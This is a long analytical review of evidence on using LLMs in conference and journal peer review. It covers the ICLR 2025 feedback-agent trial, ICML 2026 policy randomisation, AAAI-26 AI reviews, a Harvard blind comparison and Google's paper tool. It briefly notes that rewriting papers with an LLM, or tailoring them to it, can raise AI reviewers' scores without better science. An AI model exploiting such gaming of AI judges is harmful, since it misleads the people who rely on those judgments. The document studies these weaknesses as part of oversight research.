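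Poor human judgment is unlikely to explain all of the correlation between the models' errors, however. LLMs also make strongly correlated errors on tasks with known answers, where human judgment isn't the standard, and there is no obvious reason their errors would become independent when they review papers. A cautious area chair would therefore count eight matching AI scores as two or three opinions, even though the models may be right.

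A model can also match human scores without judging the science. Reviewers may reward papers with many datasets, tidy tables and confident writing, and a model that learned to do the same would agree with them quite well. That agreement could not be relied on when it mattered most, because authors can improve all of these features without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues found that having an LLM rewrite a paper can raise its AI scores without improving the science.

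Agreement with human scores is still useful for ruling out bad judges. Those scores contain some information about quality, so a model whose rankings had no relation to the average of many reviewers would probably be a poor judge. But once a model agrees with reviewers about as well as they agree with each other, a little more agreement is almost no evidence that it has improved.

Asking other LLMs to settle the disagreements does not solve the problem. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three LLMs as judges in their tests with planted errors. The judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they decided whether a review had found a known error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided, without an answer key, whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified.

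Citations offer a way to compare AI and human scores that does not depend on agreement with reviewers. *PaperScorer* (2026), which presents a model trained to predict acceptance, reports that the model's scores correlated with later citations at about 0.25 on 678 papers from ICLR 2025, roughly the same as human scores did. This is some evidence that the model picks up more than the quirks of individual committees. But it might only have learned which topics are popular, which would help it predict both acceptance and citations.

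Researchers would learn more by paying specialists to check the reasons AI and human reviewers gave on the papers where they disagree most. Newsroom America describes a suitable case from Wei and colleagues' study, a rejected paper that all nine AI area chairs wanted to accept after reading the AI reviews. When they read the human reviews instead, most voted to reject it. A specialist could check whether the human reviewers' objections were correct.

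## Randomised trials at ICLR 2025 and ICML 2026

Randomised trials can help show how AI changes the judgments of the people who use it, which comparisons of AI and human scores can't. Reviewers who choose to use an LLM may differ from those who don't in how busy they are, how well they know the subject or how fluent their English is, and any of these could affect their reviews. A randomised trial assigns the AI system, or permission to use one, by chance, so these differences tend to even out. In large trials during real reviewing, ICLR 2025 gave randomly chosen reviewers AI comments on their reviews, and ICML 2026 randomised the rules on LLM use.

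### How the ICLR system produced its comments

Thakkar and colleagues designed their Review Feedback Agent to make reviewers' existing criticisms clearer, not to supply new ones. It ran an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, which left time for small corrections. The system passed the text of the paper and the review, without the scores, through five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, each with different instructions.

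1. Two "actors" separately went through the review's criticisms and questions. They commented on any that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. The researchers used two actors to get more varied comments.
2. An "aggregator" merged the two lists, keeping the better comment wherever they overlapped.
3. A "critic" corrected or deleted inaccurate comments, checked that quotations from the paper were exact, and removed nitpicking and empty praise.
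4. A "formatter" paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review that it concerned.
5. Four automated reliability tests, also run by LLMs, then checked the result. If it failed any of them, the whole process ran once more. After a second failure, the reviewer received nothing.

The reliability tests checked that each comment contained a suggestion, addressed the reviewer rather than the authors, added something to what the reviewer had written, and had the right format. Only the critic checked whether a comment was true, and because it was the same model as the actors, it could easily have made the same mistakes. As a precaution, the researchers instructed the LLMs to point out a misunderstanding only if they were certain of it and could quote the relevant passage, so the system rarely pointed one out. Nearly half of its comments asked reviewers to make a concern about methodology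 more specific.

This makes the ICLR trial a fairly easy case of people checking AI output. A reviewer can usually tell, without going back to the paper, whether a comment like "the experiments are limited" would be more helpful with an example. Checking an AI system's claim that a proof is broken takes far more work.

### What reviewers did with the comments

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for AI comments, half of those in the second and all of those in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. Some of the selected reviews needed no comments, and 829 had comments that failed the reliability tests, which left 18,946 reviews that received comments, with an average of three or four each. The exercise cost roughly $11,000, or about 50 cents a review.

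Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and reviewers could ignore them. Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews (26.6%), compared with 9.4% of control reviews. These figures exclude trivial edits such as typo corrections and, for the control reviews, edits made within an hour of submission.

The gap of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the system's effect, because the 26.6% leaves out the selected reviews that received no comments. These were 15.7% of the selected reviews. (Thakkar and colleagues give 7.9%, but that is the share of all reviews in the trial.) If the reviewers who received no comments updated their reviews at the same rate as the controls, the figure for all selected reviews would be 23.9% and the gap 14.5 points, which is still a large effect for comments that reviewers could ignore.

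Thakkar and colleagues had an LLM compare the old and new versions of each updated review. It counted 12,222 adopted suggestions out of the system's 69,836, or about 17.5%. The count seems reliable, since the LLM agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set of 222 suggestions, but it may include improvements that reviewers would have made anyway.

Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received, and the others adopted none. Adoption rates were similar for all five types of suggestion, between 14% and 18%. If reviewers had weighed each suggestion carefully, they would probably have adopted some types more often than others. They seem instead to have decided first whether to revise at all, and then accepted most of the suggestions.

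Two of the published examples show what adopting the system's suggestions could mean. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on image classification but not on other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors about adapting the method to those tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The authors got a more useful review, but the questions came from the AI, even though the researchers didn't want it to add new ideas. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain those results. The reviewer seems to have accepted the correction but still wanted more experiments, and asked instead about a newer version of Llama on a particular dataset.

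### Randomised and self-selected comparisons at ICLR

Thakkar and colleagues report two kinds of comparison. The first compares reviews selected for AI comments with controls, and these groups differ only by chance and by the comments. The second compares reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving comments with reviewers who did not, so the reviewers chose their own group.

| Average number of words | Selected for comments | Control | Updated | Did not update |
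|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 21 | 7 | 80 | 2 |
| Authors' rebuttal | 855 | 807 | 896 | 840 |
| Reviewer's reply to the rebuttal | 116 | 110 | 129 | 115 |

Only the first two columns show the effect of offering AI comments. With the offer, reviews grew by 14 more words on average, rebuttals were 48 words (6%) longer and reviewers' replies were 6 words (5.5%) longer. The differences between the last two columns may have other causes. For example, reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update their reviews, and organised reviewers like these might well write longer replies without AI help.

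The 14-word effect is an average over everyone in the selected group, including those who did nothing, as Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the ICLR blog's summary of the trial. It therefore underestimates the comments' effect on the reviews they changed, but it is the right figure for a conference deciding whether to offer such a system to everyone.

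Authors wrote 33 more words to reviewers who received AI comments but did not update their reviews than to reviewers in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that authors wrote more because clearer reviews gave them more to respond to, but this does not easily explain the difference, since these reviews had hardly changed and authors could not see the AI comments. Perhaps authors who received one improved review put more effort into answering all their reviews. The reviewers who ignored the comments may also have been people whose reviews draw long rebuttals anyway, although this seems more likely of those who did update.

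The comments had little effect on scores. Before authors saw the reviews, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the controls. During the rebuttal period, the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the randomised groups in either period. Reviewers who had updated their reviews raised their scores more during the rebuttal than those who had not, but they may already have been more willing to change their scores.

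The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 7,700 and 3,850 papers in the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest increase in acceptances.

The main evidence that the reviews got better is a comparison in which two AI researchers read the first and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the comparison was not between randomised groups, and it covered only reviews where the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Reviewers in the control group who revised their reviews may also have improved them. The revised versions were probably longer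 too, which may have made them seem better, as it did in the padding experiment at NeurIPS 2022. A fairer test would compare random reviews from the selected and control groups and check whether their criticisms were correct.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the main findings are the same: 27% of reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, making them longer and, according to blinded evaluators, more informative.

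### ICML's two policies

The ICLR trial tested a specific tool, while ICML tested rules for whatever LLMs reviewers chose to use. ICML had banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, and its organisers surveyed some of those reviewers before setting the 2026 rules. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents to the second survey strongly preferred to review under a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed LLMs. About half would have required a ban for reviews of their own papers. Only 74 people answered, but the organisers concluded that any single policy would alienate many reviewers, so they adopted two policies.

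The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers give the paper to an LLM that did not train on their data and ask it to explain concepts, look for related work, and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. ICML also published an example of how to work under this policy, in which the reviewer reads the paper with the LLM's help, writes a summary, criticisms and an overall judgment without it, and then uses it only to polish the text.

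The trial therefore compares a ban on LLMs with permission to use them for reading and editing. Even if every reviewer had followed the rules, the trial would not have tested what happens when an LLM judges the paper.

Authors could require the conservative policy for their papers, but those who were also reviewers then had to be willing to follow it. Authors required it for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Among the reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% were happy with either. Each reviewer then followed one policy for all the papers they reviewed.

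### Randomising papers and randomising reviewers

ICML ran two randomisations within these choices. In the first, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly switched 1,686 of them to the conservative policy. All reviewers of a switched paper had to work without LLMs, while the other 15,191 papers could have reviewers under either policy. From the published totals, reviewers under the permissive policy seem to have written only about 60% of the reviews of these 15,191 papers.

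In the second randomisation, the organisers put 1,008 reviewers under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive policy. These reviewers had agreed to follow either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, which removes any difference in paper quality. They used the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

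The reviewer-level trial measures how a policy affects the reviews of people who would accept either policy, while the paper-level trial measures how a policy affects a paper, including by changing who reviews it. Reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy and got it could review papers that stayed under that policy, but not papers that were switched from it. A difference between the two sets of papers could therefore come partly from their having different reviewers, even though ICML had randomised the papers correctly.

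ICML also randomised so that it could watch for systematic differences in scores between the policies during review, and the program chairs could correct for them.

### Effects on decisions, scores and reviews

The table shows how much higher or lower each outcome was under the permissive policy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Paper-level trial | Reviewer-level trial |
|---|---|---|
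| Papers accepted | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) | Not compared |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

(Kim and colleagues do not give intervals for the first three outcomes in the paper-level trial. Those in the table come from the percentages, standard deviations and test statistics that they report.)

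ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of those that stayed permissive. Scores and confidence were also almost identical. The only effect in both trials was that reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy.

The area chairs' ratings are harder to interpret. They rated reviews from 0 to 6, and Kim and colleagues then rescaled the ratings to adjust for how strict each area chair was. Reviews under the permissive policy scored 0.08 higher in the paper-level trial, but the reviewer-level trial found no difference. The results are compatible because the reviewer-level trial's interval includes 0.08. The permissive reviews in the paper-level trial may also have scored higher because different people wrote them.

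Review length may explain part of the 0.08-point difference between the policies. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, and adjusting for length cut the difference to 0.04. ICML did not randomise length, and a reviewer who finds more problems will usually write more, so area chairs may not have been rewarding length for its own sake. But together with the padding experiment, the adjusted result is a good reason not to treat the whole 0.08 as an improvement in quality.

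The rating form created a bias in the other direction. It listed a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated" as one of the reasons for giving the lowest rating, so area chairs following the form would mark down a review that looked fully LLM-generated even if its criticisms were correct. LLM use could raise a rating by making a review longer and more polished, or lower it by making the review look artificial. The average effect on ratings can't separate these two effects.

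### What a small effect of policy says about LLM use

The near-zero effects on scores are effects of the policies, not of LLM use, because many reviewers used LLMs despite the conservative policy's ban and some did not use them under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues estimated the difference in behaviour by running samples of reviews through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. In the reviewer-level trial, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed this share by only 12.8 percentage points.

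If a policy changes what one reviewer in eight does, and this changes those reviewers' scores by half a point, the average score changes by only a sixteenth of a point. A small effect of the policy can therefore hide a much larger effect of LLM use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure the policies and not specific uses of LLMs, but do not publish the following calculation. It takes one division:

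effect of LLM use = effect of the policy ÷ change in the share of reviews with LLM use

Economists call this the Wald estimator. For scores in the reviewer-level trial, it gives 0.002/0.128, or about 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.067/0.128 to 0.071/0.128, or about −0.52 to 0.55. The trial is therefore compatible with LLM use raising or lowering a reviewer's score by about half a point on the six-point scale. This would be a large effect, because the standard deviation of papers' average scores was about 0.7.

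The paper-level trial is more precise. Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers that stayed permissive, a gap of 21.8 points. Kim and colleagues' test statistic implies a difference in scores of 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.051. Dividing by 0.218 gives an effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.23. So if the assumptions hold, LLM-written reviews probably give scores within about a quarter of a point of human-written ones on average.

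The calculation assumes that the policy affects scores only by changing whether an LLM writes some of the review. This is doubtful, because the permissive policy also let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper. A reviewer who did this but wrote the review themselves would count as not using an LLM, even though the LLM might have changed their score. In the paper-level trial, the policy also changed who reviewed the paper, which could have affected scores in either direction.

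A further assumption is that no reviewer would use an LLM only if it were banned, which seems safe enough. But the result applies only to reviewers whose LLM use depended on the policy. It does not cover those who would have used an LLM under either policy, and they may include the reviewers who relied on it most.

The detector's mistakes also affect the upper limit. If it misclassified 10% of human-written reviews and 10% of the others, the real gap in the reviewer-level trial would be 16 percentage points instead of 12.8, and the upper limit would fall from 0.55 to 0.44. Sampling error could move the limit further, because Kim and colleagues tested 500 reviews from each group and the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 19 percentage points. With a gap of 7 percentage points, the trial could not rule out an effect of a full point.

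The definition of LLM use makes the biggest difference. In the survey after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM for any purpose. This gap of 69 points would bring the limits down to about a tenth of a point:

| Trial | Measure of LLM use | Gap between policies | Implied effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
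| Reviewer-level | Text not classified as human-written | 12.8 points | 0.02 (−0.52 to 0.55) |
| Paper-level | Text not classified as human-written | 21.8 points | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) |
| Reviewer-level | Reviewers' own reports of any use | 69.0 points | 0.003 (−0.10 to 0.10) |

The last row is probably too reassuring. Most survey respondents were not in the randomised groups, many had chosen their policy, and some who broke the ban may not have admitted it. The row also combines all kinds of use. If polishing a paragraph has no effect on scores and asking for a verdict has a large effect, the average for "any use" will be small and won't match either effect.

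The same arithmetic weakens the finding about decisions. In the paper-level trial, dividing by 0.218 widens the range for the effect on the acceptance rate from between −2.7 and 1.7 percentage points to between about −12 and 8. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that the choice between these policies would hardly change how many papers a conference accepts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if reviewers went from writing all their reviews themselves to writing none of them.

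An average also can't show whether judgments became more accurate. Suppose an LLM helps reviewers spot serious errors, lowering their scores for flawed papers by half a point, and helps them appreciate difficult but sound papers, raising those scores by the same amount. If there are equally many of each, the average doesn't change, although the reviewing is much better. The average would also stay the same if the LLM misled reviewers into scoring the flawed papers half a point higher and the sound ones half a point lower. The trial's outcomes were decisions, scores, confidence, length and area chairs' ratings, none of which can be used to distinguish these two cases.

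### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The experiment NeurIPS designed for 2026 should reduce the uncertainty about who used an LLM and how. Participants use an LLM built into OpenReview, the website that hosts the review process, and the researchers log all prompts and responses. The researchers randomly assign each of a reviewer's papers to one of three conditions (no LLM, minimal guidance or structured guidance). The same person can therefore review papers under different conditions, which helps separate the LLM's effect from the reviewer's usual harshness or diligence. Both reviewers and authors must agree to take part.

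The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing handbook described a broader plan, in which every reviewer would have LLM support for some papers but not others, but said the details might change. It banned reviewers from using any other LLM, or any LLM on papers where they did not have permission. It also warned those with permission that authors might have adjusted their papers to get better reviews from an LLM.

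The two conditions with an LLM allow a comparison between structured and minimal guidance, which ICML's design did not. If reviews are better with structured guidance, then how reviewers use an LLM matters, not just whether they have one. Researchers could also use the logs to see what kind of help reviewers asked for and, in principle, to find false statements in the LLM's answers and check whether reviewers repeated them.

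Some problems remain. Reviewers in the condition without an LLM could still secretly use their own, as many did at ICML. Reviewers who learn a useful check from the LLM on one paper might apply it to a later paper they review without the LLM, which would make the conditions look more alike. People who agree to have their conversations logged may be more careful than other reviewers. Area chairs are due to assess the reviews, and they may again favour length and polish.

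NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

### What no trial has randomised

The most important missing experiment for oversight research would test whether reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. No conference trial so far appears to have randomly given reviewers correct and incorrect AI claims about a paper and measured which they accepted. At ICLR, the comments were mostly about the wording of reviews, and the researchers counted how many suggestions reviewers adopted but did not compare good suggestions with bad ones. At ICML, no one recorded what the LLMs told reviewers.

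The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a comparison of the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews alone at a major language-technology conference. According to Kim and colleagues, only a submission's authors see these reviews, and only after they have finished responding to the human ones. This protects the real decisions from bad AI reviews, but it also prevents the study from measuring how such reviews affect reviewers.

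It is also unclear when reviewers should see an AI review. A reviewer who reads it before forming an opinion may adopt its view, while one who reads it afterwards may dismiss anything that contradicts their own. AAAI-27 plans to show the AI review to every reviewer afterwards, so it will have no comparison group. A conference could test the effect of timing by randomly showing some reviewers the AI review at the start and others at the end.

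Trials have not randomised AI help for area chairs either. Nearly half of the area chairs who answered ICML's survey had used an LLM for their work, most often to edit text or combine the reviewers' views. ICML gave them no specific guidance on using LLMs. If an LLM's summary leaves out a fatal flaw that only one reviewer found, the area chair may not give it proper attention, even if the reviewers wrote all their reviews without AI.

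A direct test of reviewers' checking would need papers with known errors, like those Shah's team submitted to a conference. Some reviewers would get no AI report. The rest would get a report that mixed correct and false claims and omitted at least one real error. Researchers could then measure how many false claims these reviewers repeated, how many correct ones they dismissed, and whether they were less likely than unaided reviewers to find an error the report omitted. Randomly varying which claims were false would separate trust in the AI from the difficulty of each claim.

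False claims could harm real authors. Researchers could avoid this by writing the papers themselves, or by using published papers outside a live review process, although reviewers might then take less care because nothing depended on their verdicts. A large conference should have enough reviewers. If each judged one false claim, about 385 would be enough to estimate the share who accepted it to within five percentage points, and ICML randomised 1,920 for its policy trial.

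## Surveys, interviews and blind comparisons of AI reviews

No trial has measured how well reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, so most of the evidence about how people judge AI reviews comes from asking them. Authors and reviewers mostly say they find AI reviews useful, and in one blind comparison former journal editors preferred AI reviews to those by well-paid experts. But people can prefer a review without checking whether its criticisms are right, and few of these studies required this check.

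### How the AAAI-26 system wrote its reviews

Biswas and colleagues gave GPT-5 two versions of each paper, the PDF and a text version with the equations and tables transcribed. In early tests with the PDF alone, the model had misread mathematical notation and tables. It went through each paper in five stages, with access to its findings from earlier stages.

1. Story: what problem the paper addresses, what gap it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main claims.
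2. Presentation: whether another researcher could follow the paper.
3. Evaluations: the baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics. The model could run Python code here.
4. Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python.
5. Significance: how the paper compares with related work, which the model looked for on the web. Its instructions excluded preprints, so it could have missed a recent one with the same idea.

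The model then drafted a review, reread the draft against the paper to look for unsupported claims and factual errors, and revised it.

The organisers inspected output from the first 30% of papers before they processed the rest. Once all the reviews were finished, a second model, o4-mini, screened them for offensive language, bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. This screening revealed several papers that broke the anonymity rules. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not check whether the criticisms were true. For most reviews, the only check on accuracy was probably GPT-5 rereading its own draft.

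To audit the references, the organisers ran 100 reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's checker and looked up the ten citations it flagged. All ten works existed, and the only mistake was one wrong venue. They did not check whether the cited works supported the reviews' claims.

OpenAI donated the use of its model, which cost less than a dollar a paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewer, so a bad one could waste people's time or mislead them but could not by itself get a paper rejected.

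### What authors and committee members thought

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each human or AI review they saw, rating their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of the nine criteria that allowed a comparison. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages; negative numbers mean that respondents rated the AI reviews lower.

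| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Makes technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
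| Overemphasises minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also more likely to make errors of their own. Both can be true if the AI reviews made more technical claims, some right and some wrong.

In the 320 usable written comments, the most common praise was that the AI reviews turned criticisms into concrete suggestions for revision. The most common complaint was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were that they nitpicked and were too long. In the test with planted errors, the same system also did much worse on significance than on correctness.

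Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Slightly more, 57.8%, said they had expected the reviews to be useful, so most respondents already had a favourable view of AI reviews, if they remembered their expectations correctly.

### Who answered, and what they knew

The survey was voluntary, and few people answered it. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the 22,977 papers that received one. The committee, which had more than 28,000 members, returned 1,434. People with strong opinions are usually the most likely to answer, which could bias the results in either direction.

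Different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues pooled all the responses to calculate the overall differences, which therefore partly compare committee members' opinions of AI reviews with authors' opinions of human ones. If authors rated every review 0 for thoroughness and committee members rated every review 0.5, whoever wrote it, the AI reviews would average 0.36 and the human reviews 0.17. AI would have an advantage of 0.18 even though neither group rated its reviews higher. The size of this effect depends on how much harsher authors were, but it could account for a good part of the smaller differences. The separate results for each group are safer to use, and they consistently show that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

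Authors may have had this preference for reasons unrelated to quality. In the NeurIPS 2022 data, authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance far above similar reviews that recommended rejection. AAAI's human reviewers gave scores and the AI did not, so authors could resent only the human reviews for a low score. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

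Respondents also knew which reviews were written by AI, because AAAI labelled them. Someone who expects little of AI may be impressed by a competent review they would consider ordinary from a person. The label may also have made people look harder for mistakes, which would help explain why they thought the AI reviews contained more of them.

### Why few reviewers changed their minds

Committee members answered some questions about the AI reviews alone. Of them, 46.6% thought the AI review had raised concerns that would have been hard for a person to spot, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

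If the same people answered all these questions, at least 32% of them said the AI raised a concern that a person would have struggled to find, but did not say it changed their view. Many of these concerns may have been too small to matter, or may have confirmed what the reviewer already thought of the paper. But some reviewers may have found a concern plausible and never checked it. The questionnaire had no question about which criticisms people had verified, so the 13.8% could reflect sound judgment or lack of time.

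The figure is reassuring in one respect, because a committee that adopted whatever the AI wrote would presumably have reported more changes of mind, although people do not always notice what has influenced them. But it gives little support to the hope that AI reviews will correct human mistakes, since an AI review that finds a broken proof does not help if the reviewers don't change their verdicts.

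### AI against well-paid experts

King and Worthington removed the labels and used much stronger human reviews for comparison. They took 124 papers that university faculty had submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that arranges feedback on drafts before they go to a journal. Specialists pick the reviewers, who are well paid and know that good work may bring another paid assignment. Ten papers had two reviews, so there were 134 reviews in total. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

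Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had only the paper and rapidPeer's instructions for human reviewers. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. According to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026), it compared each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly selected pairs each.

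| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads only the two reviews | Prefers the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, with no consistent preference in the other two |
| GPT-5.5 also reads the paper | Prefers the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Former editors read only the two reviews | Prefer the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Claims in AI reviews that the paper contradicts | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
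| Claims in human reviews that the paper contradicts | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

The counts of wrong claims come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which also notes that one of the study's charts appears to show 134 wins instead of 132. GPT-5.5 favoured the AI reviews in all seven areas it compared, including methods, framing and use of sources.

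Length and polish don't seem to explain why the AI reviews won. Turner reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that they kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and also when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The length check matters because the padding experiment at NeurIPS 2022 suggests that the AI could have won by writing more.

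### Objections to the Harvard comparison

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several of the objections that critics quickly raised to the study, and adds that a win rate near 100% should itself arouse suspicion. However, a win rate does not measure how much better the winner is. If a judge always prefers the more comprehensive of two reviews and the AI review is always slightly more comprehensive, the AI will win every time by a small margin.

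Some of the critics pointed out that nearly all the papers were quantitative. This seriously limits what the study can show about the social sciences as a whole. It matters less for machine learning, where most papers are also quantitative, but King and Worthington want more evidence before anyone applies the results outside the social sciences.

Erz also reports that an LLM generated the categories GPT-5.5 used to compare the reviews, whereas Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas. If Erz is right, the categories may favour what LLMs do well. That would weaken the results for each category, but not the count of wrong claims.

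The objection to the editors is stronger. According to Erz, there are signs that they were not specialists in the papers' subjects, and EconoTimes reports that they had not read the papers. They could tell which review was clearer, more specific or more constructive, but usually not whether its criticisms were right. There were also only thirty judgments. Even if all were independent, the true rate at which such editors prefer AI reviews could plausibly be from 70% to 95%.

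GPT-5.5 had access to the paper in one of the tests, but it may share Claude's preferences, since large models, even from different companies, tend to make correlated errors.

King and Worthington helped create and run rapidPeer, which they disclosed as a conflict of interest. This conflict does not seem to have biased the study towards its conclusion, since a service that sells expert reviews gains little from showing that a model writes better ones.

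A larger problem for conferences is that rapidPeer told its reviewers to be comprehensive and help the author revise, rather than concentrate on whether the paper met a particular standard. A conference reviewer who finds a fatal error on page three can reasonably write one paragraph and recommend rejection, but under rapidPeer's instructions that would be a poor review. Turner concludes that the study supports using AI to improve papers, but that an accountable editor should decide what to publish. King and Worthington make the same distinction. They also did not measure whether authors' papers improved after revision.

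### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, both at medical journals. In one, on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

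These results may not conflict, because the first study compared what the reviews covered and the second compared editors' opinions of their quality. A review can make fewer distinct points and still read better. The models and prompts may also have differed. Judging by King and Worthington's description, neither study seems to have tested whether the criticisms were correct.

CMU, which developed the AI tool CMU Paper Reviewer, reports a closer result than Harvard's. Its researchers had specialists judge every criticism in a set of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When they compared full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The best of a paper's several reviewers is harder to beat than a single expert, even a well-paid one, and GPT-5.2 is an older model than Opus 4.8. But the large gap between 48.6% and 98.5% suggests that the choice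 of comparison and judge matters a great deal.

### Authors on Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Authors have also rated AI comments they received before submitting their papers. Google has offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors at several conferences, beginning with STOC 2026, a leading meeting on theoretical computer science. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* reports that the tool found calculation and logic errors in STOC papers. In a survey afterwards, 94% of participants called the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer, according to Andreas and colleagues.

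ICML's programme was much larger, with about 4,500 papers in the two weeks before the deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports 869 survey responses, which cover at most about a fifth of the papers. Of the respondents, 92.1% would use the tool again, 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, and 1.6% found it of no use. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments.

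Andreas and colleagues write that 54.4% of respondents at NeurIPS reported "an improvement in performance". They do not say whether the tool or something else performed better, so the figure is hard to use.

Google was involved in all of this. It built the tool, its researchers wrote up the ICML results with the program chairs, and its staff are named alongside the chairs on the ICLR post and in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, the announcement by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues. An organisation promoting a tool has some freedom to choose which answers to publish, though there is no sign that anyone altered the figures. The published figures do not show how many of the tool's comments were wrong.

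Authors' satisfaction is weak evidence because the tool was free and private, and they could ignore anything they disliked. Reports of what they did are more useful. More than a third of authors with theoretical results said they had spent over an hour fixing a significant gap that the tool found. Authors know their own proofs, and few would spend an hour repairing one just before a deadline unless they believed it was broken. The new experiments are less convincing evidence, because an author might run one only to satisfy a reviewer who could ask for it later.

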